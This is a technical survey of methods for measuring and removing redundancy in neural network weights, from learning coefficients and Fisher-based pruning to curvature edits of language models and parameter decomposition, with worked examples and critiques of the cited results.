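### Eighteen parameters arranged in a hexagon

Researchers have calculated exact coefficients for a few small non-linear networks. One is the toy model of superposition, where superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions to store them in. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version with six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time. The network compresses them into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

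$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b)$$

The matrix *W* has two rows and six columns, so it has 12 weights. The six entries of *b* bring the total to 18 parameters. Each column of *W* represents one input as an arrow in the plane.

In one solution, the six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. Rotating all six by the same angle changes neither *W*ᵀ*W* nor the outputs, so one direction is free. The coefficient is therefore (18 − 1)/2 = 8.5, compared with 9 for a regular model with 18 parameters.

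A second solution has five arrows in a regular pentagon and a sixth of length zero. The sixth output has a negative bias and stays off, so small changes to its bias and to the two weights of its arrow have no effect. These three free directions and the rotation make four, so the coefficient is (18 − 4)/2 = 7. The pentagon is simpler but has a higher loss, 0.069 compared with 0.048 for the hexagon. Chen and colleagues found that training tended to move from simple solutions with high loss to more complex ones with lower loss. Sudden drops in the loss coincided with jumps in the estimated coefficient.

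### Estimating the coefficient in a large network

In a space with millions of dimensions, nobody can measure the volume directly. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the trained weights at random and record how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here *L*ₙ is the loss on *n* training examples and β is 1/log *n*. The average runs over weights drawn with probability proportional to

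$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

which favours weights that have a low loss and lie close to *w*\*. To draw them, the program takes a long series of small steps from *w*\*. Each step combines a move downhill on a small batch of data, a pull back towards *w*\* and some random noise. The procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, costs about as much as the same number of training steps.

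A short calculation shows why the estimate counts directions. Suppose that the loss rises by *hw*²/2 along some direction. Without the pull towards *w*\*, the average rise is 1/(2*n*β), so the direction adds exactly 1/2 to the estimate, however large or small *h* is. A stiff direction and a sloppy one count the same. With the pull included, the contribution becomes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

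*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used *n*β = 30 and γ = 0.01. With those settings, a direction with *h* = 1 would contribute 0.4998 to the estimate, and one with *h* = 0.0001 would contribute only 0.115. In practice, the estimate therefore leaves out much of the contribution from the sloppiest directions, and how much depends on the settings.

Lau and colleagues first tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn and have no non-linear units. Aoyagi had derived exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates matched them closely in models with up to 100 million parameters. Ordinary networks have no exact values to compare with, so the group compared estimates between training methods in an image classifier called ResNet18. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more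 momentum all gave lower coefficients and better accuracy on test images.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), a later benchmark, gave less reassuring results. It tested five sampling algorithms on deep linear networks with known coefficients, at points with varying amounts of redundancy. All five could be accurate at some step size, but with the standard algorithm, many runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. The RMSProp-preconditioned version, which adapts the step to each weight, worked over a wider range of step sizes but gave values that were too high at the less redundant points. In a small language model, the adaptive version failed visibly if the steps were too large, whereas the standard one could return a plausible but wrong number without warning.

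No theorem yet guarantees that the sampling works, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem. They say existing proofs rely on assumptions that limit how fast the gradient of the loss can grow far from the minimum. Even the two-weight network violates these assumptions. Its loss (*ab* − 6)² is a polynomial of degree four, so its gradient can grow as the cube of the distance.

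Researchers therefore choose the settings by inspection. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* plots the estimate against the step size and looks for a plateau. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes similar checks for a related measurement. It rejects settings if the loss has large spikes or fails to level off, or if independent runs level off at different values, and it leaves the robustness of this selection to future work. Such checks show that an estimate is stable, which is necessary but not sufficient for it to be correct.

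Compression gives an independent test for large models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, considered storing each of a network's *d* weights on a grid of equally spaced values. If the grid cell around the trained weights has to fit inside the region of volume *V*(ε), the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

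For a tolerance of 0.001, this gives about 5 bits per weight in a regular model, where λ is *d*/2, and about 1 bit per weight if λ is *d*/10. The argument is informal, because a cell can be small enough in volume but the wrong shape to fit.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies saved at different stages of training. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40%. For much of training, the number of grid values needed increased linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), though the fits excluded some of the saved copies. Both quantities also increased during training, so they would have correlated with anything else that grew steadily over the same period.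 The result supports using the estimates to compare stages of training in one model. It is weaker support for the absolute numbers, which they acknowledge depend on the settings and probably differ from the true values.

### Counting the parameters that affect behaviour

Even an exact coefficient would not quite answer the question about reduction, because it groups weights by their loss and not by the function they compute. Two image classifiers can each get 5% of the images wrong, and have the same loss, while failing on different images. The definition also requires a minimum of the loss, which real training often does not reach. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, which compares the outputs of altered weights θ with those of the trained network θ\*:

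$$L_B(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_x \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2$$

This is zero at the trained weights by construction, so it does not matter whether training had finished. It is also zero at any other weights that give the same outputs on the chosen data, and positive everywhere else.

They also keep the tolerance ε finite instead of letting it shrink to zero, because a trained network contains some noise that nobody needs to explain. The effective parameter count is then

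$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\,\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon)$$

where *V*(ε) is the volume of settings with a behavioural loss below ε. In other words, the count is twice the percentage by which the volume grows when the tolerance grows by 1%. If the behavioural loss stays far below ε all the way along some direction in the region under study, a larger tolerance admits no new settings in that direction, and it adds nothing to the count.

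The paper's example has a single weight *w* and the loss *c*²*w*² + *w*⁴, where *c* is small. If *c* is 0.1, the two terms are equal at *w* = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. (The paper says the dominant term changes at a tolerance of ε ≈ *c*^(1/4), but setting the terms equal gives *c*⁴.) At a tolerance of 0.01, the fourth-power term dominates and the effective count is about 0.5. At 10⁻⁸, the quadratic term dominates and the count is 1. The same network can therefore have different correct counts at different tolerances.

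Bushnaq and colleagues leave the tolerance open but suggest choosing it to suit the question, for instance by training several networks from different random starting points and using the variation between them. They also conjecture that a redundancy-free description of a network, accurate to within ε, would need *N*_eff(ε) parameters. Of these measures, *N*_eff(ε) is the closest to the number of parameters that a reduction would aim for.

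### Teaching a network with a handful of numbers

Much smaller counts come from asking how many numbers someone has to train to improve a network at a task. Instead of adjusting all the weights, we can fix a starting point θ₀ and a matrix *P* and train only a short list *z*:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

The intrinsic dimension of a task, a measure Li and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the smallest length of *z* that achieves a chosen level of performance. Urdshals and colleagues recount that Aghajanyan and colleagues later brought RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning by training 200 numbers. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned from a large body of text. The finding helped lead to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method that freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction to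 it.

The count has since fallen much further. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed each weight matrix *W* of a language model to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_iP_i\right)V^{\mathsf T}$$

where *U*, Σ and *V* come from the singular value decomposition of *W*, the matrices *P*ᵢ are random and fixed, and only the numbers *v*ᵢ change in training. Several weight matrices can share the same numbers. The group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 13 trained numbers, which occupy 26 bytes, it solved 91% of the test problems, and with 120 it solved 95%.

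Those results came from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, but all of it concerns the task. Worked solutions also contain details of wording that the model has to learn.

The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain. The text of the paper puts the untrained model at 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. The table of results, with baselines taken from another study, lists the same model at 88.2%, which would make the gain less than 4 points. In that table the improvement is clearer on harder problems, after training on a more difficult set:

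| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Averaged over the six tests, 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the gain from training every weight, and 196 achieved 87%.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, but they only specify a change to θ₀. The changed model still needs all of θ₀ to run, which takes up about 15 gigabytes at the same precision. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have contained the knowledge to solve the problems, so that training only had to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

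Two other results support this reading. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to nearly match full fine-tuning. We would expect the opposite if the count measured the network's complexity. The count also depends on the model's earlier training. With 100 trained numbers, a small Qwen model solved 74% of GSM8K, while a Llama model of similar size solved 60%. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. A low count therefore shows that a model was already close to being good at a task. All the experiments used mathematics problems, so the counts for other skills may be quite different.

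### Equal counts for different networks

The 13 numbers have no individual meaning, because each number's effect depends on the random draw of the matrices *P*ᵢ. The coordinates of the training manifold come from distances between predictions and do not refer to any weights. A local learning coefficient is a single number, and networks that work differently can have the same value.

In the toy model of superposition, for example, Chen and colleagues list a solution besides the hexagon and the pentagon. It has five arrows in a pentagon, a sixth of length zero and a positive bias on the sixth output. The network represents five of its inputs and always outputs 1/12 for the sixth, its average value. The loss is 0.062, well above the hexagon's 0.048, but both solutions have a coefficient of 8.5. The coefficient alone therefore can't distinguish a network that represents the sixth input from one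 that always outputs its average. Chen and colleagues could tell the difference by plotting the columns of *W*, which is easy with six arrows in a plane.

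## Removing the directions a trained network is least sensitive to

Researchers can use the Fisher matrix, but not a count of effective parameters, to rank weights or combinations of weights by how strongly the network's outputs depend on them. Several groups have removed the lowest-ranked parts of trained networks. The smaller networks often still worked on common inputs, but they were rarely easier to understand.

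### How far a weight is from zero

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero. The most common method removes the smallest weights first, assuming that a small change to a weight makes a small change to the network. Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* that the size of a weight is the wrong measure of this change. They instead measure how far the network's predictions move as the weight goes to zero.

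When a weight θₖ changes by a small amount δ, the old and new predictions differ by about ½*I*ₖₖδ². Here *I*ₖₖ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix, and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two probability distributions are. Each small step therefore has a length of √*I*ₖₖ times the change in the weight. Adding up the steps between the trained value and zero gives the Fisher distance:

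$$d_k = \left|\int_0^{\theta_k}\sqrt{I_{kk}(t)}\;dt\right| \approx \sqrt{I_{kk}}\;|\theta_k|$$

The approximation holds if *I*ₖₖ hardly changes along the path to zero. The formula also treats the path that leaves every other weight unchanged as the shortest, so it doesn't account for other weights compensating. The distance that Guidetti and colleagues use for formulas allows for this compensation because it contains the inverse of the whole Fisher matrix. The two distances agree if the matrix is diagonal.

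The two-weight network *f*(*x*) = *b*·*a*·*x* shows why this score is less arbitrary than weight size. The settings *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *a* = 6, *b* = 1 both compute 6*x*. Pruning by size would remove *a* first in the first case and *b* first in the second, although removing either weight makes the output zero. The Fisher entry for *a* is *b*², so its distance from zero is |*b*|·|*a*| = 6. The distance for *b* is also 6, and neither distance changes if we choose other weights whose product is 6. The same cancellation occurs when we rescale the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU, but not when a change of coordinates mixes several weights, as in an attention head, so the score still depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

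Berman and colleagues tested the method on a small fully connected network and a small vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. They trained each on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They then removed weights in steps of 10% until none were left, without retraining, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The last three columns of the table give the share of its original accuracy that each network kept, averaged over the whole process. For the Fisher distance, they recomputed the Fisher matrix at every step.

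| Network and data | Weights and biases | Original accuracy | Pruned by size | Pruned by *I*ₖₖ alone | Pruned by Fisher distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 55,050 | 97.6% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 201,482 | 50.5% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Transformer, MNIST | 539,914 | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 545,930 | 81.2% | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

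The difference was largest for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10. Removing 60% of its parameters by size halved its accuracy, while removing 60% by Fisher distance left 97% of it. Both transformers kept more than 94% of their accuracy after losing half their parameters by Fisher distance. When half were removed by *I*ₖₖ alone, they kept only 63% on MNIST and 29% on CIFAR-10. Guidetti and colleagues pointed out the same weakness for formulas, where a very sensitive constant may already be almost zero.

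Following the changes in *I*ₖₖ along each path took several days per transformer, compared with about 36 seconds for the approximation, and made no measurable difference on three of the four networks.

The ranking is less new than its derivation. Berman and colleagues trace the Fisher-only method to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, which estimates the rise in loss from a change δ in a weight as ½*H*ₖₖδ², where *H*ₖₖ is the second derivative of the loss. Removing the weight means setting δ = −θₖ, which gives ½*H*ₖₖθₖ². If *H*ₖₖ equals *I*ₖₖ, this ranks the weights in the same order as the Fisher distance. The group did not compare its method with Wanda, a recent method that multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. The results support combining size with sensitivity but do not establish the paper's claim that its method is state of the art.

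This work has only compressed networks. The fully connected CIFAR-10 network still has about 80,000 parameters after 60% are removed, and nobody has tried to explain what the remaining ones do.

### Renormalisation without a physical scale

Pruning individual weights can miss redundancy that involves combinations of them. Bayesian renormalisation instead ranks directions in parameter space, using an idea from physics. Physicists renormalise a model of a magnet, for example, by replacing each block of neighbouring atoms with one average and adjusting the interactions so that the large-scale predictions stay the same. This relies on atoms having neighbours, whereas network weights have no natural arrangement in space.

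*Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) replaces physical distance with distinguishability. Two parameter settings are close if it takes many observations to tell them apart. As data arrive, Bayesian inference narrows the range of plausible settings. Bayesian renormalisation reverses this process by discarding data, so the range widens and some distinguishable settings become indistinguishable. It removes the sloppiest directions first, because they need the most data to resolve.

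We can see how the threshold works in the version of the two-weight network with an extra, very noisy reading of its hidden value. Its Fisher eigenvalues were 13 and about 0.00003. After *n* observations, the uncertainty along a direction with eigenvalue λ is roughly 1/√(*n*λ). With 100 observations, the uncertainty is about 0.03 along the stiff direction and 18 along the sloppy one, so a model built for that amount of data could drop the sloppy direction. With a billion observations, the sloppy direction's uncertainty would fall to about 0.006, and the model would have to keep both.

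In the full theory, dropping a parameter means averaging over its plausible values rather than setting it to zero. Guidetti and colleagues point out that this is difficult in models with many parameters. Practical versions therefore use only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and shrink sloppy parameters towards zero, which makes them much closer to ordinary pruning.

Berman, Klinger and Stapleton applied their approach to a simple autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and found that the approach sorted the parameters by how much information they carried. In *Bayesian RG flow in neural network field theories*, Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2025) derived exact results for trained networks of infinite width and ran a numerical experiment on a collection of very wide networks. For one special type of network, the procedure coincides with a standard form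 of renormalisation in physics. These results support the analogy with physics, but ordering the parameters does not explain what any of them does.

### A proposed guarantee for discarded details

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose building interpretability tools on renormalisation. A user would choose a set of features, a level of detail and the behaviours to preserve, with a permitted error for each. The tool would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their contribution to those behaviours, and an upper limit on the effect of everything it left out.

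The most ambitious aim of Greenspan and colleagues' agenda is to show that changes confined to the discarded details cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. The guarantee should cover even rare changes with potentially catastrophic effects. An auditor could then study the simplified description without worrying that dangerous behaviour, such as deception, depended on something missing from it.

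The agenda does not yet provide such a guarantee for any trained network. Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that training gives networks a natural hierarchy of detail, and they cite some suggestive observations. One involves sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as combinations of learned features. A small autoencoder may find a single feature for scientists where a larger one finds separate features for Einstein and Turing. This fits the idea of viewing a network at different levels of detail, but it does not establish a bound on the effect of the features that the smaller autoencoder misses.

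They also leave open which scale a network's features should follow and how much of the physics will carry over. They expect the first rigorous results in toy models and accept that a simplified description might still have many dimensions. They think a probabilistic limit is more achievable than a strict one. The difference matters for safety because a limit that holds with high probability could still fail in the rare cases that most worry an auditor.

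### Cutting low-curvature directions from a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed the flattest directions, those with the lowest curvature, from a working language model and tested what it could still do. A direction's curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along it, averaged over many texts. The full table of curvatures is far too large to compute.

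The group therefore used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately and builds its Fisher matrix from two much smaller ones:

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\mathsf T}], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\mathsf T}]$$

The vector *a* contains the activations that enter the weight matrix, and *g* contains the gradients of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of *G* multiplies the whole of *A*. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, *G* and *A* each have only a million entries. However, the approximation treats activations and gradients as independent.

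An eigenvector *u* of *G* and an eigenvector *v* of *A* give one direction in weight space, the matrix *uv*ᵀ, and its curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. If *G* has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and *A* has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four directions have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 20, so the first direction accounts for 60% of it. Merullo and colleagues kept the directions of highest curvature that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the weight matrix's coefficients along the others to zero.

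They applied this edit to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training text is public. In each layer they changed two of the three matrices in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens. The table compares the accuracy of the edited and original models on several kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original accuracy |
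|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

On ordinary text, the edit lowered the typical probability of the correct next token by about 17%. The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

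High accuracy on logic problems does not always mean the model reasoned well. Merullo and colleagues present one logic problem as an example of improvement because the edited model answered it correctly and the original did not. But the edited model wrongly evaluated "False or not True" as true, and a second mistake happened to cancel the first.

The group chose which layers to edit by checking how well each choice suppressed memorised passages, so the pattern in the table might differ for other layers. It is also unclear how much curvature matters. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest singular values of the weights without using curvature, suppressed recitation about as well, leaving 17.5% of a set of memorised historical quotations intact, compared with 16.1% for the curvature method. In a smaller model with a billion parameters, the curvature method did better, leaving 28% of the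 quotations intact, compared with 40% for the simpler edit.

Merullo and colleagues ranked directions by curvature alone, without considering the size of the weight matrix's coefficient along each one. Berman and colleagues' pruning results suggest that directions could instead be ranked by the size of the coefficient times the square root of the curvature, which is the Fisher distance in these coordinates. This ranking might preserve more of the model's abilities, though perhaps also more of the memorised text.

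### Why a low average can hide an important direction

Merullo and colleagues attribute the loss of memorised text to the averaging of curvature over inputs. Each memorised passage depends sharply on certain directions in weight space, but these differ from passage to passage. Averaged over all text, the curvature along each of them is therefore low, while it stays high along directions that many inputs share.

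Suppose that one direction affects only one input in 10,000, where its sensitivity is 100. Its average sensitivity is 0.01. A second direction with a sensitivity of 1 on every input has an average of 1 and ranks far higher, although the first has a hundred times more effect on the input that needs it. More generally, if an input *x* makes up a fraction *p*ₓ of the data, its sensitivity *s*ₓ can be as large as

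$$s_x \le \frac{\bar s}{p_x}$$

where *s̄* is the average. For an input that appears once in a million examples, an average sensitivity of one millionth is compatible with a sensitivity of 1. For an input that never appears in the data, the average gives no limit at all.

An exact null direction is safer in this respect. Sensitivities cannot be negative, so if their average is exactly zero, the direction has no first-order effect on any input in the dataset. A sloppy direction has a small but nonzero average, so it may still have a large effect on a few inputs.

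The results on factual questions in Merullo and colleagues' study fit this account. The edited model's accuracy barely changed for relations that are common in text, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. The researchers ordered these facts by a related measure from an earlier OLMo model, not by how often they appeared in OLMo-2's training data, so the link with frequency is approximate.

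Rarely used directions can also make a model worse. The group trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. After the group's curvature edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of these random labels, down from 82%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. The directions removed from this model had mostly stored errors, whereas some of those removed from the language model supported arithmetic and uncommon facts. Both kinds had low average curvature, so that measure could not distinguish them. An analyst who cares about rare inputs has to include them in the quantities of interest and test them separately.

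Memorised passages activated the low-curvature directions more strongly than questions with a source text did, and the edit tended to harm performance most on the tasks that used these directions most. This is evidence that arithmetic relies on narrowly used weights. It does not show what those weights compute, and Merullo and colleagues leave open whether they store memorised sums or carry out a precise general method. The edit also does not make the model smaller, since each edited matrix keeps its dimensions and full rank.

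### Networks small enough for the full analysis

For a network with a few dozen weights, we can compute the whole Fisher matrix and a confidence interval for every weight. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) does this for networks that calculate how fast a physical system is changing, which lets a computer simulate the system from any starting point.

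Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto's first example was an oscillator whose swings gradually die down. An existing design for this problem had four hidden layers and 1,362 parameters. Its Fisher matrix had no inverse, so the data could not determine confidence intervals for its weights. They compared 20 smaller designs, ranking them by prediction error, number of parameters and the width of their confidence intervals, and selected a network with one hidden layer of six units and 32 parameters.

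The small network's errors were below 1% on the training data, compared with 7–8% for the large one. From a new starting point they were about 4%, compared with 12–14%, and the large network also made the oscillations too fast. These results show that 32 parameters are enough for the task, but not that the smaller size caused the improvement, because the two networks were also trained differently. The researchers searched for a small network from the start rather than reducing the large one, so the example does not explain what the large network's 1,362 parameters had learned.

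In a second example, they supplied one of the oscillator's two equations and used a 33-parameter network to learn the other. With data from a single starting point, the widest confidence interval was 881% of the parameter's value. Splitting the same number of measurements between two starting points reduced it to 278%. So some weights were uncertain because the first experiment hardly tested them, just as common text hardly tests the directions that a language model uses for rare facts.

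The researchers then removed weights that were both uncertain and smaller than 0.1 and re-estimated the rest. This reduced the widest interval to 84% without making the predictions worse. Part of that drop may be automatic, since deleting the most uncertain weights removes their intervals from the comparison.

Narrow confidence intervals make the remaining weights more trustworthy, but not necessarily more meaningful. We could print the 32-parameter network as a formula, but its six hidden units would not correspond to separate physical forces in the oscillator. In one of their tests, Guidetti and colleagues started with a model that was already a formula, which combined an oscillating exponential expression with a fraction that helped it fit individual data points. Their method removed the fraction, and the error on held-out data fell from about 2.5 to 0.02. This result was easier to interpret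 because the parts of the formula were recognisable before the reduction, so a reader could see what had been removed and what was left.

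## Rewriting a network's weights as separate interpretable parts

Unlike a formula, a network's weights do not come in recognisable parts. Researchers have used the redundancy in the weights to look for such parts. The interaction basis describes each layer with new variables that are less redundant than the original units. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into pieces, and the network should need only a few of these pieces for any one input.

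### Why removing redundancy could reveal structure

Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the interaction basis in the same paper as the effective parameter count. They argue that redundant weights obscure a network's structure by adding connections that don't affect the output. They identify three sources of redundancy (dependent activations, dependent gradients and synchronised ReLUs), each of which suggests a simpler way to write the network.

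In the earlier example, where *h*₂ = 2*h*₁ on a dataset, only *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ matters, so we can replace *w*₁ with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ and set *w*₂ to zero. If the next layer has 100 units, this one dependence makes 100 weights redundant, and removing them disconnects *h*₂ from that layer.

The dependence might fail on new inputs, but weight decay gives some protection. This common training rule shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so it favours the weights (1, 2), whose squares add up to 5, over (5, 0), whose squares add up to 25. With the weights (1, 2), the weighted sum stays the same under any change at right angles to the training pattern, such as raising *h*₁ by 2 and lowering *h*₂ by 1. A network trained this way may therefore already be insensitive to variation absent from its training data.

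Suppose two ReLUs are synchronised, meaning they are always on or off together, and receive 2*f*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ + *f*₂. While they are on, the first output minus the second is *f*₁, and twice the second minus the first is *f*₂. If we use these two differences as the layer's variables, each depends on one earlier variable instead of two. Bushnaq and colleagues show that when a network has dependent activations or synchronised ReLUs, a suitable choice of variables always removes at least one interaction between neighbouring layers for every effective parameter the redundancy eliminates. They consider the procedure behind this result too cumbersome for real networks, where the dependence is only approximate.

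Bushnaq and colleagues also connect redundancy with modules, which are parts of a network that interact little with each other. If two modules do not interact at all, changing the redundant weights in one does not affect which weights are redundant in the other, so their reductions in the effective parameter count add together. This can fail when there is interaction, as at the singular point of the two-weight network, where two apparent reductions amount to only one. Since singular learning theory predicts that training favours solutions with few effective parameters, they expect training to favour modular networks, all else being equal. They acknowledge that non-modular solutions might far outnumber modular ones, or that a task might have no good modular solution.

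The argument leads to a formula for how strongly modules interact. At a tolerance of ε, a connection of strength *w* between two modules destroys a number of savings proportional to

$$1 - \frac{2\log w}{\log \epsilon}$$

which is 1 for a connection of strength 1 and 0 for a connection of strength √ε. With ε = 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.1 scores 0.5, so two of them tie the modules together as much as one connection of strength 1. This assumes that the connections impose independent constraints, which Bushnaq and colleagues think is rarely true.

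### How the interaction basis removes redundancy

The interaction basis deals with the first two kinds of redundancy, in activations and in gradients. For each layer, it uses two tables averaged over a dataset:

$$G = \mathbb{E}[ff^{\mathsf T}], \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[J^{\mathsf T}J]$$

Here *f* is the list of activations and *J* contains the derivatives of the network's output with respect to them. Treating the two tables separately relies on much the same independence assumption as K-FAC, the approximation that Merullo and colleagues used for their edits.

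The analyst first rotates and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, discarding directions in which they do not vary. The analyst then rotates them again to align the variables with the directions that affect the output most, and discards directions that don't affect it. The second rotation does not undo the first because the activations already vary equally in every direction.

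Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that needs less compute because it measures effects on the next layer's variables instead of on the final output. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. The last step for each layer multiplies every variable by the strength of its effect.

In the two-weight network, the hidden value is *ax*. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, rescaling the hidden value gives *x* or −*x*. Multiplying this by the size of its effect on the output, |*ab*| = 6, gives a new variable of 6*x* or −6*x* for every pair of weights whose product is 6. More generally, any invertible linear change to a layer's coordinates leaves the interaction basis unchanged, apart from reflections, unless two directions have exactly the same importance.

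### Results on small networks and language models

The group compared the new basis with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which activations vary most. These can include directions that have no effect on later layers. For each basis, the group estimated the strength of every interaction between variables in neighbouring layers and removed the weakest ones until performance fell below a threshold.

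The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers already knew that such networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies. In the middle layer, the group found about 14 irrelevant variables among the principal components of the five networks, but only 3 in the interaction basis. The variables in the interaction basis were no more likely to represent a single frequency. The two methods performed about equally well in four of the networks, and the interaction basis was clearly better only in the fifth. The interaction basis needed fewer interactions across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the feed-forward layer in only three. Its modules separated the frequencies well in one network, which the group chose because it was the simplest, and less clearly in the others.

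The interaction basis did better on five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, each with two hidden layers of 60 units. In every classifier and at every layer, it needed fewer interactions than principal components did to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. In the classifier the group examined most closely, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough.

The group also found one direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, a distinction that principal components spread over several directions. In the last layer, this direction ranked a random animal above a random vehicle 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the network's full output. The label "animal" or "vehicle" explained only 54% of the variation along the direction, so the rest could have been noise or a second function. When the group replaced each image's value along the direction with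 the average for its true category, animal or vehicle, accuracy over all ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Later layers therefore use the direction to tell animals from vehicles. Some improvement was expected, though, because the replacement gives the network part of the right answer.

In two language models, GPT2-small (85 million parameters) and TinyStories-1M (one million), the interaction basis was no more interpretable than principal components. In GPT2-small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variation in the first four variables. Most of the others had no clear meaning. One variable responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but the texts that produced moderate responses did not fit this pattern.

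With either basis, the group could remove 80–95% of the interactions in GPT2-small while raising the loss by no more than 0.1. The interaction basis performed slightly but inconsistently better in GPT2-small, and more consistently better in TinyStories-1M. The group found no evidence of modules in either model and judged that even an improvement like the one in TinyStories-1M would not have made GPT2-small's interactions understandable.

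The group says the likely reason is that a basis can't contain more variables than the layer has dimensions. The toy model of superposition represents six inputs in a plane, but any basis for the plane has only two directions. If language models also store more features than they have dimensions, no basis can give each feature its own variable.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition avoids this limit because a matrix can be the sum of any number of other matrices. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. It looks for parameter components, which add up to the network's weights and are each meant to implement one mechanism. In the paper's example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across many units and several layers, but one component, a single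 direction in weight space, could still contain it. Removing that component should change the network's output only when the network uses the fact.

The method learns the components *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on by minimising three losses together. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights θ\* and the sum of the components:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \operatorname{MSE}\Bigl(\theta^*,\ \sum_c P_c\Bigr)$$

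The minimality loss makes a few components do the work on each input. The program uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, an estimate known as an attribution. It then adds up the *k* components with the largest attributions to obtain a set of weights κ(*x*) and compares the outputs:

$$L_{\text{minimality}} = D\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(x),\ f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\bigr)$$

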